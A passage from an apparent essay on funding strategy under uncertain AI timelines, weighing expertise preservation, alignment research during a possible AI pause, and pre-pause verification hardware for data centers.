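of futures, and has to be only about seven times as good. The possibility of a halt adds some value, but slow AI accounts for more than twice as much of it. A funder who supports 25-year programmes as a hedge should do so mainly because the forecasts of fast AI could be wrong.

### Whether the pause is the time to work on AI

People who accept these numbers could still give opposite advice. Some would say that a real chance of a long pause justifies continued work on slow problems. Others would say that money and talent should go to making AI safe, because a pause would be the best opportunity anyone ever gets to do it.

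One reason to work on slow problems is to preserve expertise. If everyone assumes that AI will soon overtake their field, experienced people leave, and nobody can replace them quickly when a pause begins. The loss of nuclear experts shows how fast a small field can shrink after one large donor leaves. Keeping a core of specialists costs much less than running a full programme and lets funders expand later.

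The case for working on AI risk is strongest at the start of a pause. If the risk begins at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, researchers remove two percentage points in the first year and only 0.09 in the thirtieth. If a little more effort brought proportionally more progress, 1% more effort in the first year would cut the risk by about another 0.02 percentage points. That would prevent about 1.6 million expected deaths among people now alive, which few other causes could match for the same money.

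That calculation has two weaknesses. First, if the risk falls by only 1% a year, the first year removes 0.2 percentage points and the thirtieth still removes 0.15, so the benefit is no longer concentrated in the early years. Second, governments might pay for most alignment research during a pause, as Scher and colleagues recommend. Increasing total research effort by 1% would then cost far more than it does today, and research might be limited by permission to run large experiments rather than by money. Private donors could do more by supporting independent critics of the official programme or by funding ideas that governments ignore.

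Much of the most valuable work must be done before the pause. Kokotajlo wants engineers to build and test verification devices now, along with equipment that would restrict existing data centers to running finished models. According to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Early prototypes would cost far less and would make a pause more likely to happen and to last, which would help every slow programme that depends on it.

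A donor who can move money freely has good reason to pay for AI preparation now and for alignment research when a pause starts, then shift towards causes that take longer to show results if the pause holds and safety research slows. A malaria researcher or an animal welfare lawyer can't switch so easily, and might add little to alignment research. Biosecurity specialists have the least reason to change fields, because DNA screening and cleaner air start to help within a few years and would be useful whether or not the pause lasted.
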